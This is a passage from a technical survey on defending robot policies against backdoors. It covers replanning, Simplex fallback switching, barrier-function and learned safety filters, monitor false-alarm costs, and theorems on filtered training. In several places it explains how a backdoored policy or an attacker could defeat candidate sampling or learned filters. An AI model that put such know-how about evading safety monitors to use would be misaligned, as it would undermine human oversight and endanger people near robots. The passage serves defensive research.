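Suppose a good action for the humanoid differs from the bad one by 0.5 on each of the 17 torques. The total distance is 0.5 × √17, or about 2.1. With noise of 0.1 per torque, the best of 500 random candidates will typically move about 0.3 toward the good action, or 15% of the way. Repeated small corrections could still keep the robot upright, and the humanoid results suggest they often do. But if the attacker trained π_fail to choose actions very different from the good ones, the planner might never sample a useful action.

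Larger noise would cover a wider range of actions, but most of the extra candidates would be useless or dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that the type of noise matters too. Independent noise worked best for ants, while noise that changed smoothly from one step to the next worked better for humanoids.

The rollouts have the same weakness because the simulated robot follows the backdoored policy again after the first few steps. A good first action may score badly because the policy's later actions would undo its benefit.

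Even honest policies give limited variety when a system samples from them repeatedly. *PlanDiv* (2026) expresses the chance that at least one of *K* candidates succeeds as

C = 1 − (1 − q)^K

where *q* is the chance that one candidate succeeds if they all follow the same general approach. With q = 0.2, eight candidates give an 83% chance of at least one success. With q = 0, no number of candidates helps. In *PlanDiv*'s robot experiments, most of the benefit came from the first four candidates. Even a perfect selector would have recovered only 41.6% of the cases where the first candidate failed.

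More varied candidates do better. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) found that rewording a robot policy's instruction produced candidate actions closer to the correct one than sampling repeatedly or adding Gaussian noise, as Plan2Cleanse does. *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2027) also reworded the instruction, adding a short recovery command when an attempt started to go wrong. With noisy movements and displaced objects, success rose from about 71% to 80%. But rewording the instruction changes the policy's input, and it only helps if the policy can do the task when given a suitable instruction.

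A defender who suspects a backdoor would do better to include some candidates that don't come from the policy. ForkCast's motion planner provides one. When Wen and colleagues paired ForkCast with a policy called XR-0, which failed every disturbed trial on its own, success rose to 21.7%. The gain can't be attributed to the motion planner alone, because the camera option was also available and the policy still had to finish the task. But sampling repeatedly from XR-0 without changing the view would have helped little. For a walking robot, the outside candidate could come from a fallback controller, which the attacker had no part in training.

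## Correcting or replacing unsafe actions with a safety filter

Replanning requires finding the best available action, which is hard when a compromised policy supplies the candidates. Safety filtering is easier because the filter only has to keep the machine in states from which it can still avoid a violation.

The filter checks each action against the robot's physics, regardless of why the policy produced it. The defender therefore doesn't have to find triggers, guess how long they last or learn what normal behaviour looks like. New attacks don't require new filters either, because an attacker who controls the policy still can't change the robot's braking distance.

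This also makes a filter easier to verify than a policy. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the filter doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change that controller. That suits a defender who has downloaded a policy and can't look inside it. But Hobbs and colleagues intend the filter to add to confidence in the main controller, and they don't recommend relying on a filter alone to make an untrusted controller acceptable.

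### Fighter jets and the Simplex architecture

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system projects the path that a recovery would take and starts the recovery when that path comes too close to the terrain. It didn't have to detect that the pilot was unconscious, and a distracted pilot or a faulty autopilot would have set off the same manoeuvre.

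Hobbs and colleagues use "run time assurance" as the general name for this approach. One of its main forms is Sha and colleagues' Simplex architecture, which *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts for neural networks. Simplex has three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simpler, verified fallback controller, and a switch between them. The switch hands control to the fallback when the main controller proposes an action that would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the fallback can't guarantee safety.

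A safety filter that relies on a fallback controller has to check whether that controller can keep the system safe, which is a stricter test than whether any sequence of actions could. A robot might be able to avoid a fall by sidestepping, but if its fallback controller can only crouch, the filter has to switch to it while crouching can still prevent the fall.

Engineers can sometimes calculate the fallback's safe region in advance. Otherwise, the filter can check each action by simulation:

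1. Simulate the proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback controller.
3. Approve the action if the whole path avoids violations and ends somewhere the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as at rest.

This avoids two of the problems with Plan2Cleanse's rollouts. After the first step, the simulation follows a trusted controller instead of the suspect policy. It also doesn't need to run for the whole task, because a cart that has stopped short of a wall can stay there. The simulation still has to be accurate, and small errors matter more when the recovery takes longer.

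In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues return control to the main controller when a simulation predicts that the main controller won't trigger another switch for a set number of steps, or when the system is far enough from danger. The simulation seems the better test for a backdoored policy, since it could show that the policy is still failing.

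The designers of the F-16 system also had to decide how late it should act. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them unprotected. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

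### A cart approaching a wall

Suppose a cart is 5 m from a wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s. It can brake at up to 2 m/s², and it holds each action for 0.5 s. Stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/(2 × 2) = *v*²/4 metres, so at 4 m/s the cart needs 4 m and can still stop 1 m from the wall.

The policy proposes accelerating at +1 m/s². For any acceleration *a*, the speed and distance after one step are

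*v*′ = 4 + 0.5*a*

*d*′ = 5 − (4 × 0.5 + ½ × *a* × 0.5²) = 3 − 0.125*a*

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after one step (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4.50 | 2.88 | 5.06 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| −0.94 | 3.53 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| −2 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 2.25 |

If the cart executes the policy's action, it will hit the wall at about 3 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next step onwards. Coasting is also too dangerous. To find every safe action, we require the stopping distance to be no more than the distance left:

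(4 + 0.5*a*)²/4 ≤ 3 − 0.125*a*

4 + *a* + 0.0625*a*² ≤ 3 − 0.125*a*

*a*² + 18*a* + 16 ≤ 0

The two sides are equal at *a* = −9 ± √65, or about −17.06 and −0.94. The cart can't brake harder than −2, so the safe actions run from −2 to −0.94.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort filters by what they do with this safe set.

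**Replacement** executes the policy's action if it is safe and otherwise substitutes another safe action. With full braking as the fallback, the cart executes −2. It then has 3.25 m left and needs 2.25 m to stop, so it keeps its 1 m margin. This version needs only a yes-or-no safety check and one safe action, not the whole safe set. Another version picks a random action from the safe set, which requires knowing that set. Neither version uses the rejected action to choose the substitute, so replacement can interrupt the task more than necessary.

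**Projection** executes the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed:

minimise (*a* − 1)² subject to −2 ≤ *a* ≤ −0.94

The corrected action is −0.94, so the cart brakes less than half as hard as it would under replacement. However, its margin is now almost zero. Only full braking preserves a margin, so at the next step the cart has to brake at almost exactly −2. A small error in the model could leave it with no safe action.

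**Masking** lets the policy choose only from safe actions. If the policy chooses from a finite list, the filter removes the unsafe actions and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. Suppose the policy gives +1 a probability of 0.7, −1 a probability of 0.2 and −2 a probability of 0.1, and only +1 is unsafe. After masking, −1 has a probability of 2/3 and −2 has 1/3.

A filter can't delete options one by one from a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues propose stretching or shrinking the policy's full range to fit the safe one:

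*a*_masked = min_safe + (*a* − min_all) × (max_safe − min_safe)/(max_all − min_all)

If the cart's full action range is −2 to +2, the proposed action of +1 is three quarters of the way up. The cart instead executes the action three quarters of the way up the safe range, which is about −1.20.

Their version requires the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range. The cart's safe range is off-centre, but the formula still works for it. With 17 torques, the safe set could be much less like a box, and any box that fits inside it might exclude most of the good actions.

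Rescaling also changes actions that were already safe. If the policy had proposed −1.5, the cart would have executed −1.87. A policy that trains with the mask can learn to compensate, but one trained before the mask was added would brake harder than necessary. The defender could instead sample from the policy until it proposes a safe action, but a policy with an active backdoor might never propose one.

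With an accurate model, all three methods keep the cart from hitting the wall. They don't recover the action π_win would have chosen, and a backdoored policy can still pick the least useful safe action.

### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

We could solve the cart's problem by hand because its action is a single number. For a robot with many joints, engineers often use a barrier function, *h*(*s*), which gives each state *s* a number that is positive inside the safe region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The function must also be chosen so that, from every safe state, some available action keeps *h* from dropping below zero.

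For a cart moving towards the wall, a suitable function is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/4

The barrier function is the distance to the wall that would remain after full braking. It starts at 5 − 4 = 1 m, and the policy's proposed action would reduce it to 2.88 − 5.06, or about −2.2 m. Distance to the wall alone wouldn't work as a barrier function, because the cart would still be almost 3 m from the wall after accelerating, and a filter that checked only distance would approve the action.

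The filter doesn't wait until *h* reaches zero. It limits how quickly *h* can fall, and the limit gets tighter as the margin shrinks:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

The engineer chooses the positive number *k*. At the boundary, *h* is zero, so the condition doesn't let it fall any further.

For the cart, d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − (*v*/2)*a*, which is −4 − 2*a* at the current speed. With *k* = 1 per second, the condition becomes −4 − 2*a* ≥ −1, so *a* must be −1.5 or lower. With *k* = 2, it must be −1 or lower. A smaller *k* makes the filter act earlier and more gradually, while a larger one gives the policy more freedom until the cart gets close to the boundary.

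A large *k* can be dangerous when the machine holds each action for a fixed time. With *k* = 4, the condition would allow *a* = 0 because the cart is safe at that instant, but half a second later the cart could no longer stop in time. The earlier calculation avoided this by checking the state at the end of the step.

With several joints, the filter looks for the smallest total change to the action:

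minimise ‖*a* − *a*_policy‖²

subject to ∇*h*(*s*) · (*f*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)*a*) ≥ −*kh*(*s*)

Here *f*(*s*) describes how the state would change without any action, *g*(*s*) describes the effect of the action, and ∇*h* measures how sensitive the barrier function is to each part of the state. The second line is the same limit on d*h*/d*t*, written for a general machine. If the policy's action already satisfies this limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that does, so this is a form of projection.

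The constraint is linear in the action, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly enough for many control loops. Engineers can add a constraint for each obstacle, as long as some action satisfies all of them.

Finding a good barrier function is usually much harder than solving the optimisation. Hobbs and colleagues describe finding a large safe region as the key challenge. One rigorous technique, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, handles very general safety problems, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues consider it infeasible for more than four variables. The cart has two, while even a simplified humanoid has dozens. Other techniques scale better but may find a smaller safe region, and for complex machines, simulating the fallback is often easier.

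### Learning the correction from data

Sometimes engineers have no equations for the machine. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues showed in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) that a filter could learn the relevant part of the physics from recorded data.

Their filter tracks a measured quantity *c*, such as a temperature, that has to stay below a limit *C*. A small neural network looks at the state and estimates how strongly each part of the action affects *c*:

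*c*_next ≈ *c* + *g* · *a*

If the prediction exceeds the limit, the smallest correction has an exact solution:

λ = (*c* + *g* · *a* − *C*)/(*g* · *g*)

*a*_safe = *a* − λ*g*

If the prediction is below the limit, λ is zero and the action doesn't change.

Suppose a machine with two motor settings is at 70 degrees and has a limit of 80. The network estimates *g* = (20, 10), so raising the first setting by 1 adds 20 degrees by the next step and raising the second by 1 adds 10. The policy proposes (0.5, 0.4), which would bring the temperature to 70 + 10 + 4 = 84. The excess is 4 and *g* · *g* = 500, so λ = 4/500 = 0.008 and the corrected action is (0.34, 0.32), which brings the temperature to exactly 80. The filter reduces the first setting by twice as much as the second because the first has twice the effect.

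Dalal and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks. In two, the policy moved a ball towards a target inside a box, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls. For each task, they collected 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained the network to predict distances to the boundaries. They then trained policies with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

With the filter, there were no violations in any of the ten runs of each task. Penalising the policy for getting close to a boundary instead still led to many violations at all six penalty distances tested. The filter also helped the policies learn. In the spaceship tasks, only the filtered policies learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they could find it.

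The network needed only ten hidden neurons. When the researchers generated its training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, its predictions became more accurate but the filter performed worse. Chen, Gong and colleagues found something similar when they repaired observations for the one-legged robot, where the more accurate predictor restored less of the robot's performance.

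The simple formula corrects for only one constraint at a time, which worked in these tasks because one wall was usually much closer than the others. It also looks only one step ahead, so Dalal and colleagues set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries to give objects time to slow down. That was enough for their slow-moving objects, but our cart would need a 4 m buffer at its current speed.

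A policy acts almost at random at the start of training, so these results show that the filter can handle an unskilled policy, but not that it can handle an attacker. Random actions may rarely expose an error in the learned model, but an attacker could train a backdoor to search for them. Krasowski and colleagues class this filter among methods that offer probable safety instead of a hard guarantee.

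### Comparing the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on two balancing tasks. One was an inverted pendulum controlled by a single torque. The other was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that could move only in a vertical plane and had six state variables, two action variables and random disturbances. They calculated a safe region for each machine in advance and used it for all three methods, so differences in the results came from how each method changed the action.

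They trained policies with five algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. Every filtered policy had zero violations, as the theory predicts when the model covers all the disturbances. The differences between the methods were clearer on the quadrotor. The table shows the results of 30 test flights for two algorithms with continuous actions, PPO and TD3. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is near zero.

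| Method | PPO score | PPO actions changed | TD3 score | TD3 actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.86 | | −0.90 | |
| Projection | −0.31 | 47% | −0.25 | 26% |
| Replacement with a random safe action | −0.39 | 23% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Replacement with a fallback action | −0.27 | 27% | −0.26 | 5% |
| Masking | −0.43 | | −0.16 | |

The unfiltered policies had violation rates of 94% and 95%, so their poor scores aren't surprising. Safety and performance mostly required the same behavior in this task, because a drone that leaves the safe region is no longer balancing near its target.

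Random replacement earned the highest training reward averaged over all five algorithms, which is why Krasowski and colleagues concluded that replacement performed best. But the order changes between algorithms. Masking scored worst of any filter with PPO and best with TD3. Many of the differences are also about as large as the spread between test flights, so the ranking is weak evidence for choosing a filter for a different robot.

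There is stronger evidence that projection intervenes more often than random replacement. It changed about twice as many actions with PPO and TD3. With SAC, another algorithm for continuous actions, it changed 52% of actions, compared with 5% for random replacement. This is because projection, as in the cart example, leaves the machine on the edge of the safe region, where the policy's next action is likely to need correcting too. Krasowski and colleagues also found that small numerical errors could leave the optimisation with no solution, so projection still needed a fallback. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary.

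One recommendation is to start with a fallback action and a training penalty whenever the filter intervenes, and to use projection only if the engineer already has a barrier function or a similar formulation. For PPO choosing from a fixed set of actions, adding the penalty to fallback replacement raised the score from −0.34 to −0.19 and cut the share of actions the filter changed from 41% to 1%.

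Phan and colleagues found an even larger effect on a simulated pendulum. One policy was trained with each of its unsafe actions replaced by the fallback's action, and it learned from the replacement. After training, it proposed an unsafe action in each of 1,000 test runs, while a policy penalised during training for its own unsafe proposals never did. Training never exposed the first policy to the consequences of its mistakes, so it depended on the filter to catch them.

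A defender who has downloaded a finished policy can't use these penalties. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, the policies trained with their filters and could adapt to them, so the scores may overstate performance when a filter is added after training. The guarantee against violations doesn't depend on that training, but it does require a reasonably accurate measurement of the state.

### A constraint layer for a robot foundation model

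In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (May 2025), Tölle, Gruner and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, on about 300 demonstrations of picking up objects and putting them in a box. All the demonstrations were safe. They then put a constraint layer after the model, which had been trained without it. This is close to adding a filter to a finished policy.

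The layer uses an existing method called ATACOM, which treats the safety limits as surfaces and steers the robot along them instead of through them. It calculates

*a*_safe = *a*_drift + *a*_error + *B*(*s*)*a*_π0

The last term reshapes π0's action. Near a table, it can remove most of the downward part of a movement while keeping the sideways part. The drift term compensates for changes that would happen even if π0 did nothing. The error term is active only after a violation, such as one caused by something bumping the arm, and brings the robot back within its limits. The method is most like masking, because it converts the policy's output into a space of safe actions. However, the researchers choose *B* so that each action keeps as much of its original meaning as possible.

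The layer can also react faster than the policy. π0 supplied actions 15 times per second, while the layer updated its corrections 60 times per second. A large model that is too slow to respond to a nearby obstacle can therefore still run safely, provided the layer has up-to-date measurements.

Tölle and colleagues defined the constraints by covering the important parts of the arm with imaginary spheres and putting boxes around the obstacles. The layer had to keep every sphere outside every box. It also kept the arm inside its workspace and each joint within its mechanical limits.

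The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, the arm picked up fruit from an open table. In the second, it picked up a tennis ball about 10 cm from a large cardboard box. The third had up to three obstacles. Without the safety layer, the arm frequently hit the table in the fruit task and often knocked over obstacles in the other two, even though it had learned from safe demonstrations. With the layer, every trajectory was safe.

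The arm's success rate stayed about the same on average. It rose in the fruit task, because hitting the table had been pushing the gripper out of position. It fell in the other two, especially in the third task. Successful attempts took 25 seconds on average, up from 23. Most of that increase came from the tennis ball task, which went from 23 to 30 seconds, while the fruit task became 2 seconds faster.

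The researchers also tried a faster task, in which an arm hits an air hockey puck into a goal. They used a different model, Octo, and ran 500 simulated episodes at each of several stages of its training. Octo regularly broke the safety limits without the layer, even though it had learned from safe examples. With the layer, it stayed within them and scored about as often. The filtered policy also worked on a real table, though less well than in simulation.

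Nobody attacked either model in these experiments. But ATACOM accepts any action as input, so its guarantee should also apply to actions from a backdoored model if the constraints and measurements are correct. In the tasks with obstacles, the guarantee depends on the cameras, since the boxes come from camera images. Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes themselves to make them reliable, and they expect future systems to automate this step.

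The safety layer enforces only written constraints. Tölle and colleagues consider this its main limitation, because nobody can list every hazard in an ordinary home. Their constraints would stop the arm from crashing into the table, but not from putting the wrong fruit in the box.

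## When changing only the outputs preserves task performance

If a safeguard acts only after an alarm, the policy takes the same actions as it would without the safeguard on any run with no alarm, so its clean performance is identical. This is why replanning left Plan2Cleanse's untriggered Atari scores unchanged. The same is true of a safety filter on any run where it has nothing to correct, but not of a mask that rescales every action.

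On other runs, the loss depends on how often the safeguard intervenes needlessly and how much each needless intervention costs.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a detector wrongly flags each normal step with probability *f*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a run of *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)^T

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per step has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of interrupting a normal run of 200 steps, and it raises an average of two false alarms per run. To leave 95% of normal runs uninterrupted, it could flag only about one normal step in 3,900. PolicyGuard flagged about one normal step in ten in two Atari games.

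How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. If each one leads to a slightly worse action that reduces the return by 0.1%, two reduce it by 0.2%. If the system shuts the machine down instead, the same detector interrupts 87% of normal runs. Clustered false alarms interrupt fewer runs, but each affected run has more of them.

### Whether to act on an alarm

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether acting on an alarm is better than ignoring it. The study ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks and saved the complete state of the simulator and policy every 8 or 10 steps. It then restarted from the saved states. In some restarts the policy carried on, and in others the arm first paused, put down anything it was holding and pulled back. There were 1,562 original runs and 128,340 restarts.

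Whether the scripted recovery helped depended on the policy. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on a set of tasks with altered scenes. Only 14 of those runs contained a saved state from which carrying on would probably have succeeded, but with the scripted recovery, the number rose to 33. When the researchers weakened the policy by adding noise to its actions, there were 87 failures, and the script reduced the number from 51 to 41.

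They also calculated the value of a third response, which is to stop, reset the scene and try again. This is worthwhile only if the share of successful attempts that the monitor interrupts is below

*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d* × *c* × (*T*_fail − *t*_alarm)/(Δ + *C*)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *d* is the share of failures that the monitor detects, and *c* is the cost of one step. A failed attempt lasts *T*_fail steps, and the alarm goes off at step *t*_alarm. The denominator is the cost of a false alarm. Δ is the cost of the reset minus the cost of the time saved by abandoning the attempt, and *C* is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start. Costs are measured in resets, and the time spent on a typical successful attempt costs 0.1 resets.

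One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for a while. In 1,000 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, its effects would be roughly as follows:

| | Attempts stopped | Effect of each stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that would have failed (137) | 121 | Saves 0.09 resets | 11 resets saved |
| Attempts that would have succeeded (863) | 63 | Costs 1.24 resets | 78 resets lost |

The monitor interrupted 7.25% of successful attempts, while the break-even rate was 1.01%. Acting on its alarms raised the average number of resets per completed task from 0.30 to 0.38. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even only if it interrupted no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts, depending on the policy and when the false alarms occurred.

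On the two main test sets, no monitor clearly reduced cost compared with ignoring alarms. With thresholds tuned to minimise cost, five of eight versions raised no alarms on new data. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, but still gave no clear benefit.

In a comparison that allowed for similarities between tasks, standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 cases, but the cost measure favoured them over ignoring alarms in none of 15. The measures disagreed partly because every failure ran until the 220-step time limit, so a score that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. A rule that stopped any attempt still running at step 168, using no information about the robot, added less cost than the monitor for stalled arms.

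Alarms were more useful when failures were common. In one test with a weakened policy that failed 34% of the time, acting on a monitor's alarms saved 0.043 resets per completed task.

These failures wasted time but broke nothing. If each one had also caused damage worth 10 resets, and every correct alarm had come early enough to prevent the damage, the break-even rate for the stalled-arm monitor would rise from 1% to about 50%.

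Rare attacks leave less room for false alarms. If only one attempt in 1,000 would fail, with the same damage, even a detector that catches every attack must interrupt no more than about 1% of normal attempts to be worth using. At 200 steps per attempt, that allows roughly one false alarm every 20,000 steps. A defender who expects few attacks therefore needs either an extremely accurate detector or a response that does little harm when nothing is wrong.

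### When a safety filter costs nothing

A safety filter can reduce performance even when it raises no false alarms, by blocking actions that the policy relies on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loss can disappear if the policy trains with the filter and the filter is permissive enough.

Their theorem uses the idea of a recoverable state, from which some policy could avoid every violation forever. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is recoverable. A perfect filter φ takes a state *s* and a proposed action *a*, and meets two conditions:

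- φ(*s*, *a*) is a safe action, whatever the policy proposed.
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever the proposed action was already safe.

The second condition is hard to meet. The barrier-function filter with *k* = 1 kept the cart near the wall safe, but it was too strict to count as perfect because it made the cart brake at 1.5 m/s² or more when 0.94 m/s² would have been enough.

The theorem applies when the policy trains in an environment where every action passes through the filter, then runs with the same filter afterwards. It has three parts:

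1. The system never leaves the recoverable states, even during training.
2. A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge without the filter still converges with it.
3. A policy whose return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best that any always-safe policy could achieve.

Each run has to start in a recoverable state, and rewards must be bounded. The filter, the rewards and the environment's rules must also stay the same over time.

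The proof compares two equations for the best possible return, *V*(*s*). In the filtered environment, the policy can propose anything:

*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of [*r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ × expected *V*(*s*′)]

Here *s*′ is the state that follows the filtered action. A policy that may choose only safe actions has

*V*(*s*) = max over safe *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × expected *V*(*s*′)]

Across all possible proposals *a*, the values of φ(*s*, *a*) are exactly the safe actions, so the two maximums are over the same outcomes. The equation has only one solution because γ is less than 1, so the best return is the same in both cases.

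Suppose the cart can choose +1, −1 or −2, and only +1 is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with −2. The best long-run return is 6 after −1 and 4 after −2. A policy that trains with the filter can learn to propose −1, because proposing +1 leads to a return of at most 4. A frozen policy that always proposes +1 gets only 4.

If the filter replaced +1 with −1 instead, the frozen policy would get 6. The choice of substitute therefore affects the frozen policy's score, although the trained policy can reach 6 either way. But if an overcautious filter also blocked −1, even a policy trained with it could get at most 4.

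### Tests of the theorem and its limits

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two driven wheels. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a wall, and in the other, drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They trained five policies per method on each task.

One filter simulated up to 100 steps of a learned fallback controller after each proposed action to check that the car could stop safely. No violations occurred during training, and the final policies scored about as well as unfiltered ones on the first task and clearly better on the second. A second filter, which used a neural network to estimate safety, allowed some violations, though fewer than unfiltered training, and didn't reduce the final score.

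Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The first, for example, would reject a safe action if its fallback controller couldn't handle the resulting state. The experiments therefore suggest that a reasonably permissive filter can be good enough, at least in two fairly simple driving tasks.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a harder problem in *FAITH*. They trained a simulated humanoid with 29 joints through a learned filter designed to keep its body away from a protected region. In the walking task, the robot was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. They note that the theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because a learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

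The theorem also doesn't cover a frozen policy that never trained with the filter. Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing the safe action closest to the policy's output doesn't optimise the long-term return. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports of a more visible problem called chattering, in which the machine oscillates as the filter repeatedly overrides the policy's unsafe actions.

Opponents cause a further difficulty, because an opponent who changes strategy also changes the environment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to two-player games, but its proof requires both players to have perfect filters and take only safe actions. An attacker need not limit itself to safe actions. Gleave and colleagues' adversary won by lying on the ground, which would be unsafe if falling counted as a violation.

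Wu and colleagues also trained four-legged robots with learned filters to play a game in which each robot tries to reach the other's end of a field. In simulation, their method had the highest win rate against eight other ways of training safe policies. This suggests that filtering can work well when robots train and compete with the same filter, but it doesn't show that adding a filter to an already trained policy would work.

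### Why training with a filter can stall

The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists in the filtered environment, but practical algorithms for continuous actions rarely find the best one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) studies one reason, which it calls action aliasing. A filter that projects unsafe actions onto the nearest safe one can turn many different proposed actions into the same action.

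For the cart, proposals of +1, 0 and −0.5 all become −0.94. They lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn that −0.5 was closer to safe. If the best action is −1.5, a policy that keeps proposing +1 gets no signal to move towards it.

When an action has several numbers, the filter removes only part of the signal. In the earlier two-motor example, the filter changed (0.5, 0.4) to (0.34, 0.32). It would also change (0.66, 0.48) to the same point, because both proposals lie on the same line perpendicular to the safety limit. The policy can still learn from differences along the limit, but not from how far its proposals are beyond it.

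The effect on training depends on where engineers put the filter. If they treat it as part of the environment, the critic, a second network, learns to estimate the return from each proposed action. A perfectly accurate critic would give the same estimate for every proposal that the filter turns into the same action, so it would give the policy no direction for improvement. An imperfect critic may still give these proposals different estimates by accident, which can help.

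Alternatively, engineers can make the filter the last layer of the policy and calculate how changing the proposal would change the filtered action. That change is always zero in the direction perpendicular to the limit, however good the critic is. With TD3, which trains a policy that picks a single action in each state, this version usually did worse, and several runs failed to converge. With A2C, which trains a policy to sample actions from a learned distribution, the two versions were mathematically equivalent.

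A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward based on how much the filter changed the action:

penalty = *w* × ‖*a* − *a*_safe‖²

With *w* = 1, the cart's penalty is 3.76 for proposing +1 and 0.88 for proposing 0. Both proposals still lead to the same movement, but the difference in penalty now favors proposing 0.

Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four problems with seven training runs each. With A2C, the penalty clearly improved performance at balancing a pendulum and a drone and helped slightly with managing a building's energy use. It slightly reduced performance on a navigation task, where the best route ran close to obstacles. With TD3 and the filter inside the policy, two types of penalty improved results on all four problems, although training took 3 to 12 times as long as with the filter in the environment.

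Action aliasing is a training problem, so it can't make a frozen policy worse. It matters to a defender who hopes to fix the policy's difficulties by training it further with the filter.

### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

A frozen policy has a different problem, which is that the task can fail even when each correction is safe. Many robot-arm policies learn by imitating human demonstrations, and few demonstrations include a safety filter pushing the arm aside. Suppose every demonstration moves the arm straight from a cup to a shelf. If a filter pushes the arm 20 cm to the left to avoid a person, the camera image no longer resembles anything in the training data. The policy may then choose a poor action, which moves the arm even further from the situations in that data.

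Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this by changing the robot's speed but not its path. Their filter, PACS, works as follows:

1. The policy produces a short sequence of actions.
2. A planner turns the sequence into a smooth path that the robot can physically follow.
3. Up to 1,000 times per second, the filter calculates everywhere that the robot and any moving object could be while the robot carries on briefly and then brakes.
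4. If the robot can stop in time, it continues. Otherwise, it brakes along the same path.

The calculation allows for measurement errors and assumes a limit on how fast people and objects can move. The policy's inputs include camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so they still look normal when the robot has slowed down.

Römer and colleagues added a moving obstacle to three simulated tasks in which an arm handles objects. The table shows the share of 100 attempts that succeeded.

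| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS path planner, filter off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier-function filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, must stop before any contact | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Braking barely reduced the success rate compared with the same planner with its filter off. But even with the filter off, the success rate had already fallen from 0.91 to 0.70. Römer and colleagues attribute most of the drop in the Square task to small errors in converting hand movements into joint movements. Adding the whole system to an existing robot could therefore reduce performance even if the filter rarely intervened.

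On a real robot arm, the average success rate across three tasks was 80% with PACS and 79% without it. The tasks were sorting blocks beside a person, taking a block from someone's hand, and putting a fork into the mouth of a model face. Every unfiltered attempt broke the safety limits, while no attempt with PACS did. In the sorting task, the barrier-function filter succeeded in 43% of 30 attempts, compared with 80% for PACS. That filter often pushed the arm into positions outside the training data, from which the policy struggled to recover.

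Path-consistent braking works well if the person eventually moves. If a box blocks the path permanently, the robot will wait in front of it. A walking humanoid couldn't safely freeze mid-step. Since PACS preserves the policy's path, it would also preserve a bad path caused by an active backdoor.

A filter that stops learning before deployment can also be poorly matched to the policy it corrects. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) tested a learned filter on moving soft objects to a target. The frozen version reduced the share of safe runs from 57.8% to 18.2%, while a version that kept adapting to the policy raised it to 80.2%. A learned filter therefore needs testing with the policy it will correct.

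### Training on more varied demonstrations

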